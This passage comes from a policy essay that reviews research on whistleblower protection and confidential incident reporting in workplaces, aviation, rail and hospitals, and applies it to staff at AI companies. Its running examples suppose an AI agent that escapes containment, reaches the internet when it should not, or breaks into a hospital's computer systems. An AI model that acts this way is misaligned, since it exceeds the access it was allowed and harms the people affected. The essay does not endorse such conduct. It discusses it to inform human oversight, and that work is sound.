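This experiment is the best evidence for the objection, but it protected reporters much more strongly than a typical anti-retaliation law does, because a report in the game made dismissal impossible. Under the contributing-factor test that many laws use, a worker must show that the report played some part in her dismissal, and the employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. An engineer with a long record of poor work would therefore gain far less from a false report than a weak employee did in the Hamburg game, although she might still hope that her employer would settle to avoid a lawsuit.

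The game also had no penalty for lying. As Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge, a false accuser outside the laboratory may lose friends and future job offers, so false reports should be rarer there. But protection still led to false reports when weak employees had less reason to make them. When the researchers lowered the quality of the replacement so that employers gained nothing by dismissing a weak employee, protection still raised false reports by weak employees from 6% to 61%. In that version, protection also reduced rule-breaking by employers with weak employees from 50% to 32%.

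Requiring proof before protecting anyone is less attractive in practice than in the laboratory, because an investigation that immediately reveals the truth in the experiment can take years outside it. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. A proof requirement would also punish honest mistakes, which participants in the experiment could not make. If the test engineer's protection depended on being right, she would have a good reason not to report ambiguous events, the ones that most need a second opinion.

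A law can reasonably protect anyone who honestly and reasonably believes their report, and let investigators determine which reports are true. Agencies then need enough staff to read the additional reports. A quick first check would help, and may work better for AI incidents than for many kinds of fraud, because an investigator who can demand the company's logs can often see within a day whether the event happened, provided the company keeps them.

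### Reputation and rewards

Fear of a bad reputation is harder to recreate in a laboratory than fear of dismissal. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tried to recreate it with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some participants formed firms of one manager and two employees, and six in each session played the public. A manager could break the law to double a fund that the firm shared, at a cost of $1 to each member of the public. The employees, who profited from the crime, said in advance whether they would report it. An employee who reported it lost $2.50, and the manager paid a $7 penalty.

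The researchers varied three conditions. Some employees could earn a $5 reward for reporting. Some knew that each member of the public could send reporters a smiling, neutral or frowning face. In some sessions the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money, while in others they knew only that managers could break the rules.

| Share of employees willing to report | Public unaware of its loss | Public aware of its loss |
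|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| Faces only | 9% | 18% |
| Reward only | 59% | 21% |
| Reward and faces | 40% | 57% |

When the public did not know about its loss, the prospect of being judged lowered the share of employees willing to report by about 15 percentage points on average. When the public did know, the prospect of being judged greatly increased reporting if there was a reward, but made no clear difference otherwise. Each group had only 20 to 34 employees, so the 9% is two people out of 22. The average effect when the public did not know is statistically significant, but neither of the two comparisons it averages is significant by itself.

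A near miss resembles a case in which the public does not know it has lost anything. Someone who reports a runaway agent that harmed nobody may expect to look disloyal for no good reason, while someone who reports an agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems can expect some gratitude. If AI workers think this way, keeping the reporter's name secret matters most for near misses.

The employees seem to have been too pessimistic about what the public would think of reporters. When the public did not know about its loss and there was no reward, 72% of its members sent reporters a smiling face and 11% sent a frowning one. Across all the sessions, 63% sent approval and 4% disapproval. This pessimism is an inference, because Butler and colleagues measured what employees decided and not what they feared, but it suggests that a chilling effect could come partly from misjudging what other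 people think. Telling staff how many of their colleagues respect people who report might be a cheap way to reduce that effect.

However, a frowning face from a stranger is much less serious than a ruined career. The researchers deliberately left out messages from co-workers and managers, whose opinions could decide whether an AI engineer finds another job. The results therefore apply more to embarrassment than to blacklisting. They also don't show how a company would respond to a threat to its own reputation, since only individual employees could report in the game.

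Rewards made employees more willing to report in three of the four comparisons. Paying employees did not make them more sensitive to disapproval or lower the public's opinion of them. But payment could also make employees less willing to report, as Fiorin found in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment at Afghanistan's Ministry of Education. Fiorin asked employees to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work, and offered some of them money for reporting absences. The payments could discourage reporting because people disliked being paid to harm a colleague. The Santa Barbara employees, by contrast, were reporting a manager for a crime against outsiders. An engineer whose report could end a teammate's career may feel more like the Afghan employees.

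### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied American workers who risked their jobs, not the few dollars at stake in a laboratory experiment. The study used large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income a worker loses if dismissed without making the workplace safer or the employer more tolerant. If complaints rise after an increase, fear of losing income had probably kept some workers from complaining.

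Workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in firms that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos judged more likely to retaliate because they had weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This pattern fits the explanation well, because workers who are unlikely to face retaliation gain little from insurance against it.

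States didn't raise benefits at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a state might raise benefits in a recession, when struggling firms also spend less on safety. The concentration in badly run firms doesn't fully rule this out, since those firms may be the first to cut safety spending.

The rise in violations partly answers the objection about false reports. If the additional complaints had all been baseless, inspectors should not have found more violations. But the new complaints may still have been less likely to be valid than the old ones. For example, if 100 complaints had led to 50 violations and 150 complaints then led to 60, violations would have risen even though only a fifth of the additional complaints had uncovered one.

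Inspectors depend on employees' complaints, which prompt more than half of the US workplace safety agency's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025). *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that deterring workers from complaining makes workplaces less safe. Immigration enforcement is a harsher threat than most AI engineers face, though engineers on employer-tied visas are in a similar position.

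### Two Danish reforms

Denmark passed laws to protect people from punishment for what they reported, rather than soften the punishment afterwards as unemployment benefits do. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, and gave them limited immunity in return. The Patient Safety Act of 2004 similarly required hospital staff to report events that harmed or could have harmed patients, and did not allow them to be disciplined because of their reports.

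Each law introduced a duty to report and a protection together, so researchers cannot attribute a later rise in reports to the protection alone. Some people report because they feel safe, and others because the law now requires it. New reporting systems also tend to bring training, publicity and simpler forms. Researchers would need a comparison group to separate these effects, such as hospitals that adopted the duty a year before the immunity. A national law that applies to everyone at once does not provide one.

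It is even harder to tell from report counts whether a reform made anyone safer. Suppose an air traffic control centre has 200 near misses a year and controllers report 10% of them, or 20. After a reform, they report 60%. If the centre learns from the reports and near misses fall to 150, it will receive 90 reports. If near misses instead rise to 250, it will receive 150. The reporting rate improves equally in both cases, but the centre receives more reports when near misses rise.

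A fair test of whether protecting reporters improves safety needs a measure of safety that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. A study of air traffic could use radar recordings of aircraft that came too close, and a study of hospitals could review randomly chosen patient records. Even then, better equipment or a change in traffic could explain an improvement. The programmes that aviation and medicine have run for decades have the same problem.

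Still, the Danish laws address people's fear of being punished for the mistakes they report, which ordinary anti-retaliation law does not. If the engineer who reports the agent's escape also left the machine connected, California's SB 53 forbids her employer to punish her for the report but does not protect her from punishment for the mistake. A rule like Denmark's would also protect her when she reports her own mistake.

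### What carries over to AI companies

None of these studies took place at an AI company or tested a safeguard on AI staff. But garment workers reporting by phone, students in Hamburg and American workers with safety complaints all reported more when they had less to lose. Their jobs and countries differ so much that it would be surprising if AI engineers were an exception.

At a 20% risk of dismissal, an additional $10,000 in unemployment benefits would reduce the test engineer's expected loss of $400,000 by only $2,000, or 0.5%. To affect her as much as higher benefits affected other American workers, a safeguard would have to cover her shares. Contractors without equity are more like the workers Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied, and cheaper forms of insurance could make a real difference to them.

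In Hamburg, protection changed the behaviour of the people receiving the reports as well as the people making them. Lawmakers tend to overlook this effect, which probably carries over to AI incident reporting. A new AI office that protects reporters generously but can investigate only a few of their claims could detect less than before.

Garbled reporting would be the easiest of these safeguards to test on AI staff. An outside organisation would have to run the survey, since employees who don't trust their company with an honest answer are unlikely to trust its software either. It could ask employees whether in the past year they had seen a model breach its safety limits and kept quiet about it. Half would answer directly, and half through software that records some answers as "yes" whatever the employee said. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% with direct answers to 6% with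 garbling, roughly what happened with physical harassment in Bangladesh, the survey would need about 900 answers if the software forced exactly one answer in five to "yes", as it did there. It would need about 3,000 if the software instead flipped each "no" at random with a 20% chance. Forcing a fixed number protects employees slightly less, because a manager who sees three "yes" answers in a block of ten, and knows that the software forced two, can be sure that at least one is real.

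## Surveys of workers and follow-up studies of people who reported

Researchers need surveys and follow-up studies to learn how many workers are afraid to begin with and what happened to those who spoke up, because experiments cannot measure either. The results depend heavily on how researchers word the questions and on who is still available to answer them. Ordinary questionnaires probably also miss some of the most frightened people, since garment workers in Bangladesh disclosed more harassment when software protected their answers.

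### How many workers report, and how many feel punished

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American non-profit, has surveyed employees about misconduct at work since 1994. Its latest US report (ECI, 2025) uses 2023 responses from more than 2,800 employees of for-profit companies. Of these employees, 46% had observed misconduct. Among those who had observed it, 64% reported it, and 49% of those who reported it perceived retaliation. This means about 14% of all respondents perceived retaliation for reporting. ECI's announcement gives no response rate.

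In an earlier edition of the survey, described in IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012), perceived retaliation ranged from snubs by colleagues to pay cuts. Only 22% of reporters felt any retaliation, less than half the latest figure, yet 65% of observers reported, almost the same share as in 2023. If fear of retaliation alone determined whether people report, reporting should have fallen as perceived retaliation rose. But *State of Ethics Compliance in Workplace* (2021) explains that ECI revised its measures in 2017, so the two editions may not be comparable.

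Between 2020 and 2023, perceived retaliation fell, but so did reporting, from 71% to 64%. Fear of retaliation alone doesn't easily explain these figures either. One possible explanation is that the workers most exposed to retaliation had stopped reporting. Only people who report can suffer retaliation for it, so a company's retaliation rate can be low because people are too scared to report.

ECI also found that "on-the-road" staff, who work at client sites or changing locations, were far more likely to experience retaliation than office or remote workers. Of the groups in the survey, they are the most similar to outside evaluators who work briefly at an AI developer's offices.

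Other surveys give very different rates because their questions differ. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting. EY appears to have asked all employees, while ECI's 49% covers only people who had reported. As a share of all workers, ECI's figure is about 14%, so the two results are much closer than they seem. EY also found that 43% of board members had kept quiet about a concern in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees, so seniority evidently doesn't make speaking up easy. Board members are among the people who decide whether a company reports its own AI incidents.

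### What people say they would do

More than 85% of employees tell Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, that they would report misconduct if they saw it, but fewer than half of those who do see it report it (*When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*). Ethisphere's 2025 data include 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies in 58 countries. The two percentages describe different groups, though, because most of the 85% may never have witnessed misconduct. Misconduct may also be most common in the companies where it is hardest to report, which would produce a gap even if everyone did what they said they would.

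*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. It found that personal traits, workplace conditions and features of the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had actually reported it. A survey could find, for example, that AI engineers with supportive managers are much more willing to report a runaway agent, but that support might matter a good deal less when an agent has actually escaped and the report would embarrass the same manager.

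Nurses show a similar gap between what they say they would do and what they do. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 papers covering at least 3,782 nurses. In one study, 84% said they would not hide an error out of self-interest. In another, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it.

### Why hospital staff keep quiet

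Most of the detailed research on workers staying silent comes from hospitals, which routinely ask staff to report errors. In *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017) reviewed 110 articles published before June 2014 and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, followed by the reporting process itself, with 110 mentions.

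But only ten of the 161 concerned damage to a career, such as losing a job. Fear of being sued accounted for 30, fear of blame for 24 and fear of being judged for 22. Anti-retaliation law would do little about most of these. The count may understate fear, though, because Archer and colleagues classed 22 complaints about missing anonymity or confidentiality as problems with the process, and people who want anonymity presumably fear some consequence of reporting.

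Aljabari and Kadhim (2021), in *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, found that fear was an important barrier in 19 of 30 studies and lack of feedback in eight. Response rates for the surveys among them ranged from 16% to 88%. Fear was much less prominent in the United States (three of eight studies) than elsewhere (16 of 22). Workplace climate came up most often in the American studies, in five of the eight. However, two of those five list the same number of pharmacists, 5,339, from a national database, so they may cover the same people.

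Smit and Peddle's more recent review also found that fear was the main theme, though none of the papers it covered came from the United States or Britain. It also describes nurses who were unaware that there was anything to report, rather than afraid. Some regarded near misses as a routine part of the job, and in one study 52% thought a medication error should be reported only if it was serious. An AI engineer who sees agents access the internet when they shouldn't every week might also come to regard this as routine, and protection from retaliation would not change that.

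The way researchers ask also affects which reason for not reporting ranks first. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* covers 232 nurses who had failed to report such an exposure. When asked about each reason separately, 45% strongly endorsed fear of being blamed or judged careless, and 38% strongly endorsed a process that was too long or complicated. When asked for the single most important reason, 14% chose the process, making it the most common answer. Fear of blame tied for second with not knowing how or where to report, at 12.5% each. The list had separate entries for blame, damage to a career, and colleagues or managers finding out, so nurses who were afraid to report may have been divided among those answers.

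In a radiation-oncology service that had adopted a new reporting system, the biggest obstacle to reporting was the time it took, not fear. *Learning in radiation oncology* reports that 31% of staff named this obstacle in 2019 and 35% in 2021. A shorter form is a cheap remedy that needs no legislation.

### Fear or futility

A worker may also stay silent because she thinks nobody will act. The annual staff survey of Britain's National Health Service offers the best comparison of this belief with fear, because it covers both. The NHS (2026) invited more than 1.5 million staff in England to take part in autumn 2025, and 49% did. In NHS trusts, 60.3% agreed that they "feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me", but 47.6% were confident that their organisation would address the concern. For unsafe clinical practice, 71.1% said they would feel secure raising a concern, and 55.5% were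 confident of a response.

| Setting | Fear | Futility | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS staff, any concern | 40% did not agree they felt safe | 52% were not confident of action | Futility |
| NHS staff, unsafe clinical practice | 29% did not agree they would feel secure | 45% were not confident of action | Futility |
| Hospital errors outside the US (Aljabari and Kadhim) | Barrier in 16 of 22 studies | Lack of feedback in 6 of 22 | Fear |
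| Hospital errors in the US (Aljabari and Kadhim) | Barrier in 3 of 8 studies | Lack of feedback in 2 of 8 | Fear, narrowly, but workplace climate leads both |
| Companies that Ethisphere assessed | Main reason for silence | Doubt that wrongdoers will face consequences, "another big reason" | Fear |

The NHS percentages overstate both problems somewhat, because they count staff who neither agreed nor disagreed as not agreeing. Lack of feedback is also a rough measure of futility, since a hospital can fix a problem without telling the person who reported it. Even so, I don't think measurement explains the whole difference.

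The hospital studies mostly concern errors that staff may have made themselves, and a nurse who gave the wrong dose has obvious reasons to be afraid to report it. The NHS survey covers concerns of every kind, many of them about understaffing or management, where a worker may feel safe speaking up but expect nothing to change. Both situations arise at AI companies. An engineer who left a machine connected when it was supposed to be offline has similar reasons to be afraid, while one who thinks her company is releasing a model too early may worry more that nobody will listen.

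These rankings are based on how many people give each reason, not on how much it affects their decisions. In the reporting inequality, the risk of retaliation can keep an engineer with $2 million to lose from reporting, even if the engineer thinks retaliation is unlikely.

The same person often has both reasons for staying silent. In *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers*, British radiographers said that managers ignored complaints and that in small departments everyone knew who had complained. Someone who reported from a team of twelve AI engineers would be similarly easy to identify. Reporting also seems more futile when recipients don't reply. A South African nurse quoted in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* saw no point in reporting without getting feedback. An anonymous channel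 therefore needs a way to send replies to the person who reported.

### What AI staff say

There is very little survey evidence from the companies that build the most advanced models. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes three answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The third thought an anonymous leak to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

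Wilson and colleagues give no sample size or response rate, and they chose the quotations for a paper that supports a federal whistleblower law. Three answers are too few to show how common these beliefs are, but they show that a worker can stay silent because she misunderstands her legal position. A better law would not help such a worker until someone told her about it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, makes a broader claim in *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies*. It concludes from interviews with current and former staff that many don't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One interviewee found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. But the post contains the same remark about subtle consequences, word for word, so it is not fully independent of the evidence in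 Wilson and colleagues' paper.

AIWI has also designed a larger survey with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can answer questions about reporting channels, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to publish a report.

The design protects respondents but makes the results somewhat less reliable. AIWI doesn't know how many people saw the invitation, so it cannot calculate a meaningful response rate, and it has to screen out impostors with industry trivia and checks for inconsistent answers. It promises to collect no metadata but says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to validate responses. The two statements may refer to different data, but a cautious engineer would notice the apparent contradiction.

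Self-selection could distort the results in either direction. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are afraid to report, the true share is 10%. If half of those 100 take part in a survey, along with 5% of the other employees, 50 of the 95 respondents will be afraid, or 53%. If only one of the 100 takes part, along with the same 45 others, the share will be one in 46, or 2%.

Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, ran a bigger survey of people who use AI at work. HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* reports that it covered 2,400 executives and employees in Britain. Among employees, 28% had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. But 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising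 concerns about AI. These workers mostly have no equity in an AI developer and no secret logs to protect, so their answers are weak evidence about employees of frontier laboratories. Executives at those laboratories may well be just as optimistic, since employees who fear retaliation are unlikely to correct them.

### What happened to those who spoke up

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they found that employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed because they exposed the fraud.

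The 82% is based on at most 37 cases (17% of 216) and on the employees' own accounts of why they lost their positions. But it is far higher than the rates in surveys, and exceeds the rate in NHS records by even more.

Since the 2010s, NHS staff have been able to take concerns confidentially to Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in their organisations. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) counts 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, of which 475 (2.6%) showed signs of detriment for speaking up. Of the 5,304 workers who gave feedback, 74% said they would speak up again. But most cases have no feedback, and a worker whose career stalls a year later may never tell the guardian. Only 17% of the cases involved patient safety, and many of the rest were about colleagues' behaviour, which may threaten an employer less than an allegation of fraud.

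| Source | People or cases counted | Share with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| National Guardian's Office, 2025 | Cases that NHS staff took to a guardian | 2.6% |
| EY | Employees who faced retaliation or saw it | 16% |
| ECI, 2023 | US employees who reported misconduct | 49% |
| Beri and Baker | Well-known whistleblowers | 57 to 67% |
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Named employees who exposed corporate fraud | 82% |

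Much of this spread could come from who is in each sample. Suppose 100 people report problems and 30 suffer retaliation. Half of those 30 leave, along with five of the other 70. A survey of current staff will then find 15 victims among 80 reporters, or 19%. Suppose also that one in ten of the original 30 goes public, compared with one in a hundred of the other 70. On average, that produces three public cases with retaliation for every 0.7 without, so 81% of the public cases will involve retaliation, even though only 30% of all reporters suffered it.

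ECI's survey has a milder form of the first problem because it covers employees of many companies, so it can include dismissed reporters who have found another job, but not those who never found work again. Collections of AI cases have the second problem. AIWI has documented six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies, and these cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

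Later careers are even harder to track. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that many of the whistleblowers they studied had to move to another industry, and often to another town. Blacklisting could explain this, but people may also leave an industry out of disgust, or because a long legal dispute has left a gap in their work history. Nobody has measured how often AI companies refuse to hire people who have reported incidents. Like AI evaluators, temporary NHS workers depend on being invited back, and they told the National Guardian's Office that they feared losing future shifts if they spoke up.

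The study of people who reported violence by a co-worker avoids some of these problems because it followed their employment and earnings for at least five years, but the violence itself may have caused part of the loss. A comparable study of AI staff would have to enrol people when they first raised a concern, before anyone knew how the company would respond, and keep following them after they left. It would also need a comparison group of colleagues who saw similar incidents and said nothing, who would be the hardest people to find.

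## Confidential reporting systems in aviation, rail and hospitals

Workers often stay silent because they are afraid and doubt that anyone will act. American aviation has been working on both problems for fifty years. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines.

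### From the regulator to NASA

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting incidents. The FAA started one in April 1975, as *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) recounts. The FAA offered limited immunity to people who reported promptly and to others involved in the incident, but not for crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

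The reports first went to the FAA, which could suspend a pilot's licence. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, explains that people are reluctant to reveal their mistakes to an authority that can discipline them or cost them money. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA, which did aviation research and had no power to punish anyone, would receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

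The FAA had offered immunity before NASA was involved, which suggests that a promise not to punish reporters is less effective when the agency making it also receives the reports. This is fairly weak evidence, since the FAA had run its own programme for only three and a half months when it signed its agreement with NASA.

*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) reports that NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, over 99% of which included the reporter's identity. Pilots were evidently willing to give NASA their names, although they also needed proof of filing to claim immunity. In the same period, Billings and colleagues sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received 108 responses, 70 of which described action under way. These responses were some early evidence that reporting achieved something.

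### One pilot's report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report about a flight in California. He had briefly crossed a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport, without putting anyone in danger. The controller had told him to stay clear, but another radio call blocked part of the message, and he thought he had permission to enter.

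The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure. The form has an identity strip for the pilot's name and contact details, and a separate space for an account of what happened. NASA stamps the strip with the time of receipt, and its analysts check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. Accascina's report described neither. If it had revealed an urgent hazard, NASA would have removed the identifying details and alerted the FAA promptly.

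According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details and add the answers to the record. NASA then deletes anything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved, and returns the identification strip without keeping a copy. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the rules, said this would normally happen within 72 hours, while the current version says only "within a timely manner". The report is then anonymous rather than just confidential, because NASA's files no longer contain a name that a court could order it to disclose or that someone could steal.

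Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record and select some for a public database. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to people who can.

The returned strip becomes valuable if the FAA learns of the violation elsewhere, for example from the controller. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
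- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The waiver of penalties is a policy in an advisory circular that lacks the force of law, so the FAA could withdraw it more easily than the regulation.

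The requirement that a violation be "inadvertent" excludes some unintentional violations. In 1979 an airline captain unintentionally landed at the wrong town in Wyoming, and a federal appeals court refused him the waiver in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982). The court compared someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. Only the first spill is inadvertent, because the second person chose where to put the cup. The law firm Shackelford describes a later case in which the NTSB again found a pilot's conduct neither deliberate nor inadvertent. If the same rule applied to AI, an engineer who mistyped a network setting would probably qualify for immunity, but one who skipped a check to save an hour might not, even if she never expected the agent to escape.

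The waiver also binds only the FAA. An airline that recognises the story and guesses who wrote it can still discipline the pilot.

### What the counts can measure

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to NASA's briefing. In April 2026 NASA said that ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports in total and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February.

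These figures show that people use the system, but not how common any hazard is, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. Some of the growth may come from airlines, which can now forward copies of reports from their internal systems, rather than from more people writing reports. Pilots filed 69% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics 3%, possibly because there are fewer mechanics, or because mechanics use other channels or worry more about their employers. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

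NASA once tried to measure how common aviation hazards were by telephoning a sample of pilots and asking how often they had experienced particular events. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the survey found at least twice as many near collisions and runway incursions as other government monitoring systems showed.

Even people who run a reporting system can find its totals hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects reports from business-aviation operators, saw its monthly total fall from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). The foundation said better safety or the end of winter weather might explain the drop, but cautioned that employees might be participating less. AIN thought lower participation could be the likelier explanation, because reporting through other channels had stayed high. The foundation's *2025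 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the decline encouraging, but promised to watch for "reporting fatigue".

Underreporting is easier to estimate when more than one channel covers the same events. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems, which draw on many sources. An AI regulator could make a similar rough estimate. Suppose companies report 40 incidents, employees separately report 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The companies have reported 12 of the employees' 30 incidents, or 40%. If they report 40% of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of about 100, of which the regulator knows about 58. The true total is probably higher, because a conspicuous incident is more likely to appear in both lists. Whoever receives the reports would also have to match the two lists before removing the details needed to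 match them.

It is even harder to show that ASRS has prevented crashes. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system's work has prevented, but it has issued more than 8,150 alerts and credits the system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

### Protection from the employer

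Many American airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which also protects workers from their employer. A committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the company does not discipline the worker and the FAA does not seek a penalty. The committee rejects reports of crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

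Between January and June 2026, business-aviation workers filed 760 reports through the programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026). Of these, 703 (92%) were "sole-source", meaning that the FAA had no other evidence of the event, so the authorities would probably never have heard of these events without the reports. Immunity also seems unlikely to have been the only motive, because many of these workers could have kept quiet without anyone noticing.

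The Federal Railroad Administration began testing a similar arrangement in 2007. Workers send reports to its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which NASA operates. NASA removes the identifying details and passes the reports to a team of managers, union representatives and officials, who look for causes. For events that qualify, the railroad agrees not to discipline the worker and the regulator agrees not to take enforcement action.

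*Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) found that one site moved 31% more cars between incidents after C3RS began, which is about 24% fewer incidents per car. Derailments are hard to hide, so this result depends much less on workers' willingness to report than a count of close calls would. But it comes from a single site whose managers and unions had chosen to take part, and they may have been improving safety in other ways too.

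Large freight railroads were slow to join. They promised to join after a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, but the Associated Press reported that talks then stalled, partly because the companies wanted to keep the right to discipline some workers who filed reports. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, started a trial with about 1,000 workers in 2024.

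The European Union requires similar protection by law. Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation workers to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours of learning about them, and lets them report anything else voluntarily. Employers may not use a report against the staff or contractors who wrote it or are mentioned in it. Authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies.

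| System | Who receives the report | What the regulator promises | What the employer promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (US aviation) | NASA | No fine or suspension for qualifying violations, even if it learns of them elsewhere | Nothing |
| ASAP (US aviation) | Joint committee of company, FAA and usually union | No penalty if the committee accepts the report | No discipline if the committee accepts the report |
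| C3RS (US rail) | NASA, then a joint review team | No enforcement for qualifying events | No discipline for qualifying events |
| Regulation 376/2014 (EU aviation) | Employer or national authority | No proceedings over inadvertent breaches known only from reports | No punishment based on the report, for staff or contractors |

The European regulation protects contractors, and similar protection in AI would matter a great deal to outside evaluators. Like the Danish reforms, the regulation also protects the people it requires to report.

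### Just culture in practice

The European regulation puts into law a rule that safety specialists call just culture, under which organisations do not punish honest mistakes but do punish gross negligence and wilful violations. The test is whether a person's conduct was in keeping with their training and experience. If a worker has reported an incident, the employer may punish them only for wilful misconduct, or for both severely disregarding an obvious risk and profoundly failing to take the care that was evidently needed.

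Suppose the test engineer who found the agent online had also set up the machine. If she had mistyped a setting, she would clearly deserve protection. If she had skipped a check that her whole team routinely skipped, the European rule would probably still protect her, though the American court might call that a choice, like leaving the coffee cup on the edge of the table. Finding out why the team skipped the check would be more useful than punishing her. If she had turned off the monitoring software because it kept interrupting her test, knowing that the agent could then reach the internet, she would have a much weaker case for protection.

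A manager who wants to dismiss an engineer can always describe a mistake as gross negligence, so it matters who decides whether it was. European aviation companies must consult staff representatives when they write their internal rules, and workers can complain to a national body. In the American programmes, the union often takes part in the decision. Few AI engineers belong to a union, so an AI company would need someone else in that role, preferably someone it could not dismiss.

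### Hospitals and the limits of privilege

American hospitals worry more about patients' lawyers than about regulators. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses to a Patient Safety Organization, an outside body on a federal list. These documents become privileged, so patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record. The Act also forbids a hospital to punish employees who report in good faith.

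Courts have disagreed about how far the federal privilege extends. State laws require hospitals to keep records of certain incidents, and a hospital may use the same form for those records and for its confidential reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold an incident report that state rules required it to keep. The US Department of Health and Human Services took a similar position in 2016 on records that hospitals create to meet outside obligations.

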